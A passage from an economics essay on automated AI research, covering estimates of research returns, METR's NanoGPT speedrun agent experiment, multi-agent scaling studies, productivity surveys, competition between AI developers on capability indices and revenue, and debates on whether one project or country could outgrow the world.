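The paper also suggests a way to estimate the middle factor without asking engineers. If AI labour depends on both the quality of the model and the computing power used to run it, the gain per index point equals the value of quality relative to quantity, multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older studies imply a relative value of 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a developer would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach a gain of 15 per cent per point, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would barely be enough. No developer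 has published that share, and the relative value comes from a 2023 study of much weaker models.

### What the calculations leave out

The models disagree partly because they hold different things fixed.

| Model | What stays fixed | What can grow | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chips | Software, with AI doing all the research | Close to the threshold, on weak data |
| Forethought | Chips | Software, with AI doing all the research | r between 0.5 and 2 |
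| Davidson and colleagues | The share of work that AI has automated | Software, chip technology and, in one case, the whole economy | Explosive growth from 13–20% automation if it includes hardware |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Chips and human researchers | Software and the help that AI gives to research | 15% needed per index point, about 9% observed |

When a company's AI models improve, they bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, so estimates that hold chips fixed show only what software can do alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes this effect in a larger version of its economic model but doesn't put numbers on it. If research feedback is 0.56 and two thirds of research spending goes on computing, the paper's formula implies that each index point would have to raise the developer's budget by about 4 per cent for growth to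 sustain itself. A single developer might manage that by taking customers from its rivals, which the industry as a whole cannot do. But developers' budgets still depend mainly on what investors expect, so it's hard to tell how much of the growth in those budgets comes from better AI models.

AI may also improve some parts of its own development much more than others. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use 50 units of resources, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's use tenfold reduces the total from 100 to 55, but cutting it a thousandfold reduces the total only to about 50. Overall efficiency can't more than double until somebody improves the other step. The paper predicts such spurts of growth, probably in areas where it is easy to check whether a change worked.

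Faster progress in algorithms may not make AI more useful in general. AI systems could become excellent at research tasks with clear goals, such as making training run faster, without improving as much at work that requires data from the outside world. A developer's algorithms could then improve rapidly while its customers noticed little difference.

Like the estimate for chips, these values of r describe whole fields rather than single companies. If one developer does a fifth of all AI research and r is 1, doubling its research eventually raises its stock of ideas by 20 per cent if all developers share their discoveries, and by 100 per cent if none do.

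## Experiments and workplace studies: what extra AI research effort yields

Growth-rate estimates of r rely on historical data, in which staff, chips and ideas increased together. An experiment can hold the problem fixed, change only the amount of effort and measure how much progress follows. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported such an experiment in July 2026.

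### Agents and people on the same problem

The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

To find an AI agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become a better buy than the agent, METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors had spent about 140 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours per 1 per cent. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind each record from the code, then scaled those estimates up to match the contributors' figures, which gave about 16 hours per 1 per cent. Valuing the time at $150 an hour, METR rounded the cost to $2,500 for each 1 per cent.

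Six AI models then worked alone on the record version from March 2026, which took 86 seconds. Each could use 32 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days, including on experiments. METR repeated the runs to rule out lucky timings, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5 per cent faster, while GPT-5.5 managed about 1 per cent. At METR's price for human work, $10,000 would have bought a gain of about 4 per cent.

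The horizons depend heavily on that price:

| Assumed cost of a 1% improvement by people | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

For the newer models, each doubling of spending brought a roughly equal gain, so going from $2,000 to $4,000 helped about as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000. Experiments took up 70 to 90 per cent of most budgets, and METR thinks the agents ran many of them inefficiently. A better set-up would have cut costs, but METR doubts it would have raised the final speed-up much. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain, because some of the changes worked only for this exact target.

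This experiment measures progress itself, but on a very small model and with agents that had no human help. The starting program already contained some improvements made by AI, so fewer easy ones may have been left. Stronger models have come out since.

Human contributors needed about the same number of hours for each 1 per cent improvement throughout the period in which training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. That implies a difficulty exponent, β, of about zero, as in Romer's original equation. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the estimates of hours are rough. The contributors said that good ideas were getting scarcer but that their tools and intuition had improved. They also borrowed from published research, and METR's figures leave out the work behind that research. Improvements may appear to have stayed equally easy to find partly because more and more people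 outside the contest were producing ideas.

### Why a second run adds so little

If an agent can do better than a person with $1,000, a developer might expect to get twice the gain by running it twice. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why that fails. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach the whole tree. The share of improvements still to be found is then

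share left = s × e^(−ax − py) + (1 − s) × e^(−py)

where s is the share within the agent's reach, x and y are the amounts spent on agents and on people, and a and p are the speeds at which each finds what it can reach.

Suppose the agent can reach 40 per cent of the improvements, and each unit of spending on it finds 70 per cent of the remaining improvements within its reach. Each unit spent on people finds 20 per cent of all remaining improvements.

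| Units spent | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 39% | 49% |
| 4 | 40% | 59% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is two units. With twice that budget, the agent would find only another 3 per cent of the improvements. A sensible developer would stop even earlier, at about 0.9 units, because beyond that point an extra dollar yields more improvements if spent on people.

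When people take over again, they improve the program at the same percentage rate as before. Each new agent therefore brings a one-time jump, whereas the usual growth models predict a lasting rise in the rate of improvement. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a similar training program over two days. About 20 of them worked, and together they cut training time by 11 per cent. Karpathy called the gains real but not groundbreaking. Cunningham and Shetty give only a loose estimate of what agents could then add to a well-studied problem, equating it to about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

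If the model is right, a developer gains little by running twice as many copies of an agent that its rival also has, since both soon find the same improvements. It gains more from a better agent. One that can find 60 per cent of the improvements, rather than 40 per cent, would give the developer 50 per cent more to find, and a larger developer may be able to train such an agent first.

The model assumes that finding one improvement doesn't make others easier to find. That is a strong assumption, because a new human idea often leaves many settings to tune, and agents are good at tuning. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge this, and add that frequent releases of new models could make a series of jumps look like smooth progress. The model also leaves out the help that agents give to people.

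### Adding agents to one problem

METR varied the budget of a single agent, while other experiments vary the number of agents. The largest, in *Agensh* (2026), had groups of up to 1,024 agents rebuild existing software within six hours. On the document converter pandoc, the version built by one agent passed 34 per cent of the tests, compared with 51 per cent for 128 agents and 55 per cent for 1,024. Each doubling up to 128 agents added an average of 2.4 percentage points, and each doubling after that added 1.4. Rebuilding a known program should be easier to divide among agents than research, since the tests define the goal from the start.

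Results on research-like problems are more mixed. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat one on three of four tasks. Their best score on a programming-contest problem was 21 per cent higher than the single agent's, but they did no better at training a small language model, the task closest to a developer's own research.

How AI agents coordinate can matter as much as how many there are. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports on agents that tried to make programs for AI chips run faster. Agents that shared their findings and had specialised roles produced programs with 1.9 to 27.5 per cent less delay than agents working independently, and 1.3 to 33.9 per cent less than agents that shared findings but had no special roles. The second range has a higher maximum, so sharing alone must have done worse than no sharing in at least one case, perhaps because the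 agents all settled on the same idea too early.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to work as an organisation of up to nine agents, with a chief executive agent that hires specialists. The trained organisation beat a single copy of the model on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and by an average of 3.6 points across all 16. Two other models without this training scored lower on 12 of the 16 when they worked in the same kind of organisation. This supports Trammell's argument that the number of useful researchers depends on the methods for coordinating them.

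Even for the trained model, most of the gain comes from extra computing. A single agent allowed to produce as much text as the whole organisation achieved about four fifths of the gain. The organisation's main advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the time. On the EdgeBench benchmark, Zarov and colleagues found that organisations progressed more slowly at first, while hiring and planning. Those with two or four specialists overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours of estimated running time and stayed ahead for the rest of the 12 hours measured.

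### Crowding or difficulty

Diminishing returns in a short experiment can have two different causes. Suppose one agent speeds up a program by 4 per cent in a day, and four agents speed it up by 8 per cent. The four may have repeated each other's work, which would mean a duplication exponent, λ, below 1. Or the second 4 per cent may have been harder to find than the first, in which case a single agent working for longer would have slowed down too. A developer could reduce duplication with better coordination, but that would not make further improvements easier to find.

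To find out, an experimenter can let the single agent continue until it also reaches 8 per cent.

| Time one agent needs to reach 8% | λ | Cause of the diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.5 | Duplicated work |
| 3 days | 0.8 | Both |
| 4 days | 1 | Rising difficulty |

Both groups have then solved equally hard problems, so any remaining difference in total effort comes from working in parallel. The time the single agent takes to make each successive improvement shows how fast difficulty rises.

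The pandoc results allow a rough version of this comparison. A group of 128 agents had passed 30 per cent of the tests by the 30-minute check, while a group of 8 took until the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.4. This estimate is imprecise because the checks are far apart, and it comes from rebuilding software.

Agents can also slow down because they get stuck, which could be mistaken for good ideas running out. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, four parallel agents improved their score on the programming-contest problem by only 1.2 per cent over the second half of their budget. On another problem, a team whose agents periodically cleared their memory finished 15 per cent ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs.

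A decisive test would compare groups of 1, 4, 16 and 64 agents on the same research problem and let each smaller group run for up to four times as long as the next larger one. The number of chips should grow with the number of agents; otherwise the test would measure returns to only one input. Each group would need several runs, because one lucky discovery can decide a result. Some runs should clear the agents' memory. At METR's rate of $10,000 per agent for five days, running the largest group for five days and the others for twenty would cost about $1.5 million, or $7.4 million with five repetitions. That is about an eighth of one per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing for research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026.

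Starting some groups from older versions of the program would give a second measure of difficulty, but only with models that don't already know the later improvements. When METR tried a November 2024 version, Claude Opus 4.7 named later records and applied them from memory. The experimenter should also test the resulting methods on much larger models, because a method that helps a tiny model may be useless to a developer.

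Another comparison would address rivalry between developers by having two teams work on the same problem, first in secret and then with access to each other's results. One team would have twice as many agents and chips as the other. Comparing the larger team's lead under the two conditions would show how much of it depends on secrecy.

### From more code to faster progress

Workplace studies cover real projects, but most of them don't measure progress. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that code submissions per developer had reached 2.09 times their baseline. That number would also rise if developers split the same work into smaller submissions.

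Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Activity is close to effort, releases are output, and downloads roughly indicate whether anyone found that output useful. If both percentages applied to the same developers, doubling their coding activity would go with only 19 per cent more releases.

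Part of the gap probably arises because someone still has to decide what to build and check the result. In a test described in METR's *Notes*, a series of informal research updates, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Merged code has at least become part of the company's software, but its volume doesn't measure whether the models improved. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase implies that coding agents have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's individual researchers. If a researcher's output follows a formula like Jones's production function, and code has a weight of one third, then eight times the code doubles the output (8^(1/3) = 2).

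Technical workers surveyed by METR reported productivity gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, while Anthropic's staff put theirs at about four times. These answers measure perceived output. People have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, and they may count low-value work they would otherwise have skipped. Both organisations advise caution about these figures.

Anthropic has also assessed its progress as a company, which is closer to what a rival would care about. It found no sustained doubling of its development speed that it could attribute to AI. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, likewise places the model below Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

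The survey and this finding can both be right, because research effort also includes computing. If people supply only a third of it, they would have to become eight times as productive to double the total. But the finding doesn't prove that AI's contribution is small, because the company's spending on computing for research, training and internal use rose about fivefold in a year, and some of its progress must have come from the extra chips. To separate AI's contribution from that of the chips, Anthropic could give randomly chosen research teams its newest model a few months before the others, keep their computing budgets equal, and compare how much each team's work improved the next model.

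## Observation of companies: does the larger one pull ahead?

We can compare developers' models, revenues and spending without knowing their research methods. But to interpret the comparison, we need to know how large a gap to expect. An idea benefits whoever can use it, so the gap depends on how much of each developer's research reaches the others.

### What a lead should look like

Suppose one enterprise has twice the chips, staff and research effort of another, r is 1, and output is the stock of ideas multiplied by the rival inputs. If each can use all the other's ideas, they have the same technology and the larger one produces twice as much. If neither learns anything from the other, the larger one eventually has twice the ideas as well, and its output approaches four times the smaller one's.

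The table adds the cases in between and converts the gap in ideas into months. The conversion assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that the two enterprises don't repeat each other's work.

| Share of the other's research that each can use | Ratio of ideas in the long run | Ratio of output | How far the smaller one trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 4.0 | 7.6 months |
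| One tenth | 1.75 | 3.5 | 6.1 months |
| One third | 1.40 | 2.8 | 3.7 months |
| Half | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.4 months |
| All | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0 |

At this pace, a lead would appear quickly. If the two enterprises start with the same ideas and then keep everything secret, the ratio of their output rises from 2.0 to 3.3 in the first year and to 3.8 in the second, then barely changes. A lead that kept widening for five years would need another explanation, such as faster growth in the larger enterprise's inputs, or AI doing the research with an r of 1 or more.

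A lag of a given number of months matters more when progress is faster. If efficiency triples every year, a company four months behind needs 3^(4/12), or about 1.44, times as much computing to train an equally good model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* mentions that by 2026 better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700. That is about 2.5-fold a year, which would make the factor for a four-month lag 1.37. If automated research ever improved algorithms 30-fold in a year, the factor would be 3.1, though followers would presumably have AI to help them copy.

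### Larger firms in other industries

Basu and Fernald (1997), in *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production*, estimated that a typical American industry has constant or slightly decreasing returns to scale. This broadly fits Romer's replication argument, because the inputs they measured (labour, machines and materials) are all rival. Their estimates don't measure what a firm gains by doubling its research too.

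Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, reviewed evidence that research spending rises roughly in proportion to a firm's size within an industry, while patents and innovations per dollar of research fall. They argued that both patterns, which seem at first to favour small firms, follow from an advantage of size. A large firm can apply each improvement to more units, so it can profit from projects that a small firm would reject.

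Suppose that two firms can choose from the same four projects, each costing $500.

| Project | Saving per unit | Worth to a firm selling 100 units | Worth to a firm selling 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Second | $6 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Third | $4 | $400 | $800 |
| Fourth | $3 | $300 | $600 |

The smaller firm carries out two projects, which save an average of $8 per unit each and $16 per unit in total. The larger firm carries out all four, so its average saving per project is lower, at $5.75 per unit, but its total saving is higher, at $23. Low research output per dollar can therefore be a sign that a large firm is using its size well, although a slow bureaucracy would produce the same statistic.

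The kind of research firms do also changes with their size. Akcigit and Kerr (2018), in *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, separated improvements to a firm's existing products from innovations that take it into new ones. In their data on American firms, improvements rise somewhat faster with firm size. A dominant firm may therefore be very good at improving its products and still miss the one that replaces them.

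Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931 that a firm's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size. Later studies often found that small firms grow faster than large ones, at least among firms that survive. Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2013), in *Who Creates Jobs?*, attributed most of this difference to firm age, because young firms tend to be small and those that survive grow quickly. After accounting for age, they found no systematic relationship between firm size and employment growth.

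Even under Gibrat's rule, some firms end up far ahead. If every firm has an equal chance each year of growing by 20 per cent or shrinking by 10 per cent, a firm that happens to grow ten years in a row becomes about six times as large, while one that shrinks ten years in a row loses about two thirds of its size. Large firms have gained market share in many American industries since the 1980s, but we can't tell from a single company's rise whether size caused it.

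### Who has led in AI

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides the longest record of leadership in AI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

This sounds like a race in which nobody can stay ahead, but OpenAI was often replacing its own model. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, only nine of the 17 changes brought in a different company. Adding up the days between releases gives a different impression of the period from 14 March 2023 to 9 June 2026:

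| Company | Separate periods in the lead | Days in the lead | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 1,020 | 86% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 124 | 10% |
| Google | 2 | 39 | 3% |

Whenever another company passed OpenAI in those years, OpenAI was back in front within twelve weeks. Some advantage, whether resources, staff or an early start, kept it near the top, but this doesn't show that its lead grew. The next table compares the leading model with the best model from any other company. The scores come from Epoch AI for the first three rows and from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, for the last.

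| Date | Leading model | Best model from another company | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | GPT-4 (126.2) | Claude Instant (121.1) | 5.1 |
| End of 2024 | o1 (142.7) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (135.2) | 7.5 |
| End of 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | 2.0 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (169) | Claude Opus 5.5 (169) | 0 |

The gap fluctuates a good deal between these dates (it was 5.8 points in late April 2026) but shows no tendency to widen. The best scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the lead was equal to more than six months of progress at the end of 2024 and less than two months at the end of 2025. In October 2026 Google's best model was 3 points behind those of the other two companies, or less than three months of progress.

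Size may still bring an advantage. Anthropic's spending on computing for research, training and internal use rose about fivefold in the year before it caught up, so it may no longer have been much smaller. The size of the whole company is also a poor measure. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta both have far more revenue than OpenAI, yet Google led for 39 days and Meta never did. The amount of research effort going into these models should be what matters, but neither company publishes it.

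### What the rankings leave out

A model counts as the new leader if its estimated score is higher at all, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. One of Epoch AI's tables puts Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, below GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3. Another puts Claude Fable 5 ahead, at 162.5 to 161.7. The tables differ because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds tests. Whether there was a ninth change of company therefore depends on which table one uses.

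A single index also hides differences between kinds of work. When GPT-6 Astra took the overall lead with 166 points, it led in math but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

Different organisations also rank the models differently. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But users who compared anonymous answers on the website Arena that month put Gemini 4 Carbon first and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, gives their ratings as 1,527 and 1,503. On the usual rating formula, a 24-point difference means users prefer the first model about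 53 per cent of the time, which is close to a tie.

The most serious omission is models that outsiders can't test. Epoch AI's data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, dated May 2026, as unreleased and give it no overall score. A developer that used its best model only for its own research could be pulling ahead while the public rankings stayed level. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October, so for about two weeks the public ranking was behind what some customers already had. Private leads may be longer, but nobody outside the companies has data tracking them over time.

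### How quickly others catch up

Models with published weights provide another test of imitation. Anyone with enough chips can run them, so a company can match the best of these models without doing any research of its own. According to Epoch AI, open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Edwards and Emberson (2026) report in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the average lag was three months in October 2025. The one-month increase is slight evidence of a widening lead, and it could be noise.

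If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, this lag limits the leader's advantage in ideas to a factor of about 1.44 over anyone who can run an open model. A developer with twice as many chips as such a company would produce about 2.9 times as much, compared with 4 times if none of its ideas spilled over.

Four months is probably a low estimate of the lag. The average gap in index scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months. They also describe a trial in which six AI models attempted 11 tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open models struggled even with those. An index built from standard tests may therefore make open models look closer to the best than they are in practice. A seven-month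 lag would correspond to a factor of 1.9.

Even a seven-month lag is short given how much less some followers spend. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model, in June 2026. It scored 152, a level Google had passed seven months earlier with Gemini 3 Pro. In the periods that Denain and Wu studied, OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai on computing for research and training. With an r of 1 and no spillovers, a 23-fold difference in research would eventually put the smaller company almost three years behind (ln 23 / ln 3 = 2.9).

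Z.ai's lag of only seven months could mean that size matters little or that followers learn a great deal from leaders. An r of about 0.2 would produce that lag without any spillovers. If r is 1, Z.ai would have to benefit from about half of OpenAI's research. Most of the estimates of r for software are well above 0.2, which favours the second explanation.

This comparison is rough. The spending figures are from 2024 and early 2025, a dollar may buy more research in China, and much of OpenAI's research went into products that Z.ai doesn't make. Z.ai could also learn from developers other than OpenAI. But the calculation leaves out Z.ai's smaller training budget, which should have put it further behind. The comparison would have to be far off for imitation to have been unimportant.

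### Revenue

OpenAI had revenue of about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, according to press reports, and Anthropic had $1.16 billion. The smaller company then grew much faster. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year since it reached $1 billion, while OpenAI's had grown 3.4-fold a year after reaching the same level. At those rates, Anthropic would close a 3.7-to-1 gap in about 15 months.

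Comparing the companies' growth from $1 billion removes the most obvious objection, that percentage growth is easier from a small base. But the companies also differed in ways that don't depend on returns to scale. OpenAI reached $1 billion first, when fewer businesses were buying AI. Anthropic entered a market that OpenAI had helped create, and it concentrated on programmers, who turned out to be willing to pay a lot.

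Anthropic's growth has also slowed as the company has become larger. After rising 14-fold in a year, its revenue grew at an annualized rate of 4.7-fold in the third quarter of 2026. If size raised a company's growth rate, we would expect growth to speed up, unless a shortage of chips or stronger competition hid the effect.

Accounting choices also affect the comparison. When cloud companies resell Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts the full sale price as revenue and records the cloud companies' fees as a cost. A developer that counted only its own share of such sales would report less revenue from the same customers. Revenue arrives after the research that produced it, so today's figures are weak evidence of who has the best unreleased model.

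### Could one project outgrow everyone else?

All these comparisons so far concern companies whose research still depends on people. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether automated research would let one project leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky developed his case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

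Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design could use each improvement immediately, without waiting for suppliers or trading partners. He took human evolution as evidence that intelligence doesn't run into steep diminishing returns. Human brains are only three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet only humans developed science and industry. Chimpanzees also had no way to copy the improvements in human brains.

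Hanson replied that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements from many sources. Firms and even cities depend on the rest of the economy for nearly everything they use, so a lone project would have to out-innovate the whole world to leave it behind. He also argued that pioneers gained a smaller advantage with each great change in human history. The first farmers displaced most of their neighbours, but Britain's lead in the industrial revolution was modest by comparison because other countries could copy its methods.

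In terms of the growth models, Yudkowsky expected a high r and little spillover, while Hanson expected large spillovers. They could have agreed about r and still disagreed about the outcome. Events since 2023 look more like what Hanson described, with several developers staying within months of one another and all of them depending on the same chip makers. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when AI does most of the research, which it doesn't yet do.

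Forethought's essay on countries argues that the largest economy would outgrow the rest in a world where AI can do both mental and physical work. The first objection is that countries that trade freely grow as a bloc, and the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output. If growth is proportional to size, a bloc of all the other countries, which produce the remaining three quarters, would grow three times as fast as the United States.

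A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the world. Forethought thinks this is plausible, since a gain like Britain's in the industrial revolution would raise the United States' share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the machines that the Dutch company ASML supplies to chip factories. Forethought replies that if an end to trade cut every country's output to a third, each country's share of world output would stay the same, and very high growth rates might make up the loss within weeks or months. A leading country could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to negotiate better terms.

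This reply seems too easy because it depends mostly on the assumption that everyone suffers equally. Chips are an essential input to the growth that is supposed to make up for the loss, and a bloc that controlled them might lose far less than the others.

Imitation is even harder to rule out. Much of the value of American AI would come from combining it with factories, workers and raw materials in other countries. In Forethought's example, German workers use American AI to learn how to build better robots in existing German factories. Germany then has the robots and the factories that make the next generation of them. American developers would compete for such contracts, and would lose much of their revenue if the contracts were banned.

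A bloc that did pull ahead might also split. If 51 of 100 equal people can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Forethought doubts that this risk would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country, whose government could prevent a breakaway.

A technological lead would end once everyone reached the limits of technology. Forethought suggests that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space before then, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It's unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim more than 60 per cent of those resources. If it couldn't, claiming them would preserve its lead without increasing it.

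The essay describes a race in which a single company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. The company could not buy that much. But if it had $1 trillion of machines that could copy themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, which is Forethought's estimate for the period just after AI matches human abilities, it would have only $1.7 trillion by then. The essay's author now thinks faster doubling is more plausible than before, because software may improve greatly before the race begins.

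Judging by the record so far, nine months is a long time to keep a monopoly. OpenAI's longest unbroken lead since GPT-4 lasted about seven months, in 2025, and its rivals were only a few points behind. A company with such a monopoly would also need its government not to intervene while it built up that much industrial power.

### Secrecy against imitation

Departing staff have been one of the main ways that ideas spread. Former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and the two companies now share the top of Epoch AI's index. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in 2025. In July 2026 it released a model that scored 150 on the index, the same score OpenAI's GPT-5 had eleven months earlier. California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

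AI systems that do research can't resign and take their knowledge to a competitor, so using them would close this route. Trammell adds that in some growth models, technological development benefits tremendously when researchers don't leave to start competitors. Fewer people would also need to know how the best models work. The danger would then come more from theft of the model weights. A rival that copied them would gain the leader's whole AI research staff, limited only by the chips to run it, whereas a departing employee takes only one person's knowledge.

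Rivals can also learn from the products a developer sells. They can train on a model's answers, as Anthropic accuses MiniMax of doing, and they can take apart physical products such as chips and robots. Developers can make this harder by restricting access. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, only to approved security customers. Competitors without access can't learn from its answers, though they do learn that such a model is possible.

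However, restricting access to models reduces sales, which pay for chips. Suppose again that one developer has twice the other's resources, r is 1 and each can use half of the other's research. The ratio of their outputs is then 2.5 to 1. If the larger developer restricts its models so that its rival can use only a tenth of its research, while it can still use half of its rival's, the ratio rises to 4.2 to 1. But if the lost revenue also cuts the larger developer's resources by a quarter, the ratio is only 2.6 to 1. Secrecy therefore most benefits a developer that can raise money without selling its strongest models, or that gains more from using them in its own research than from selling them to customers.
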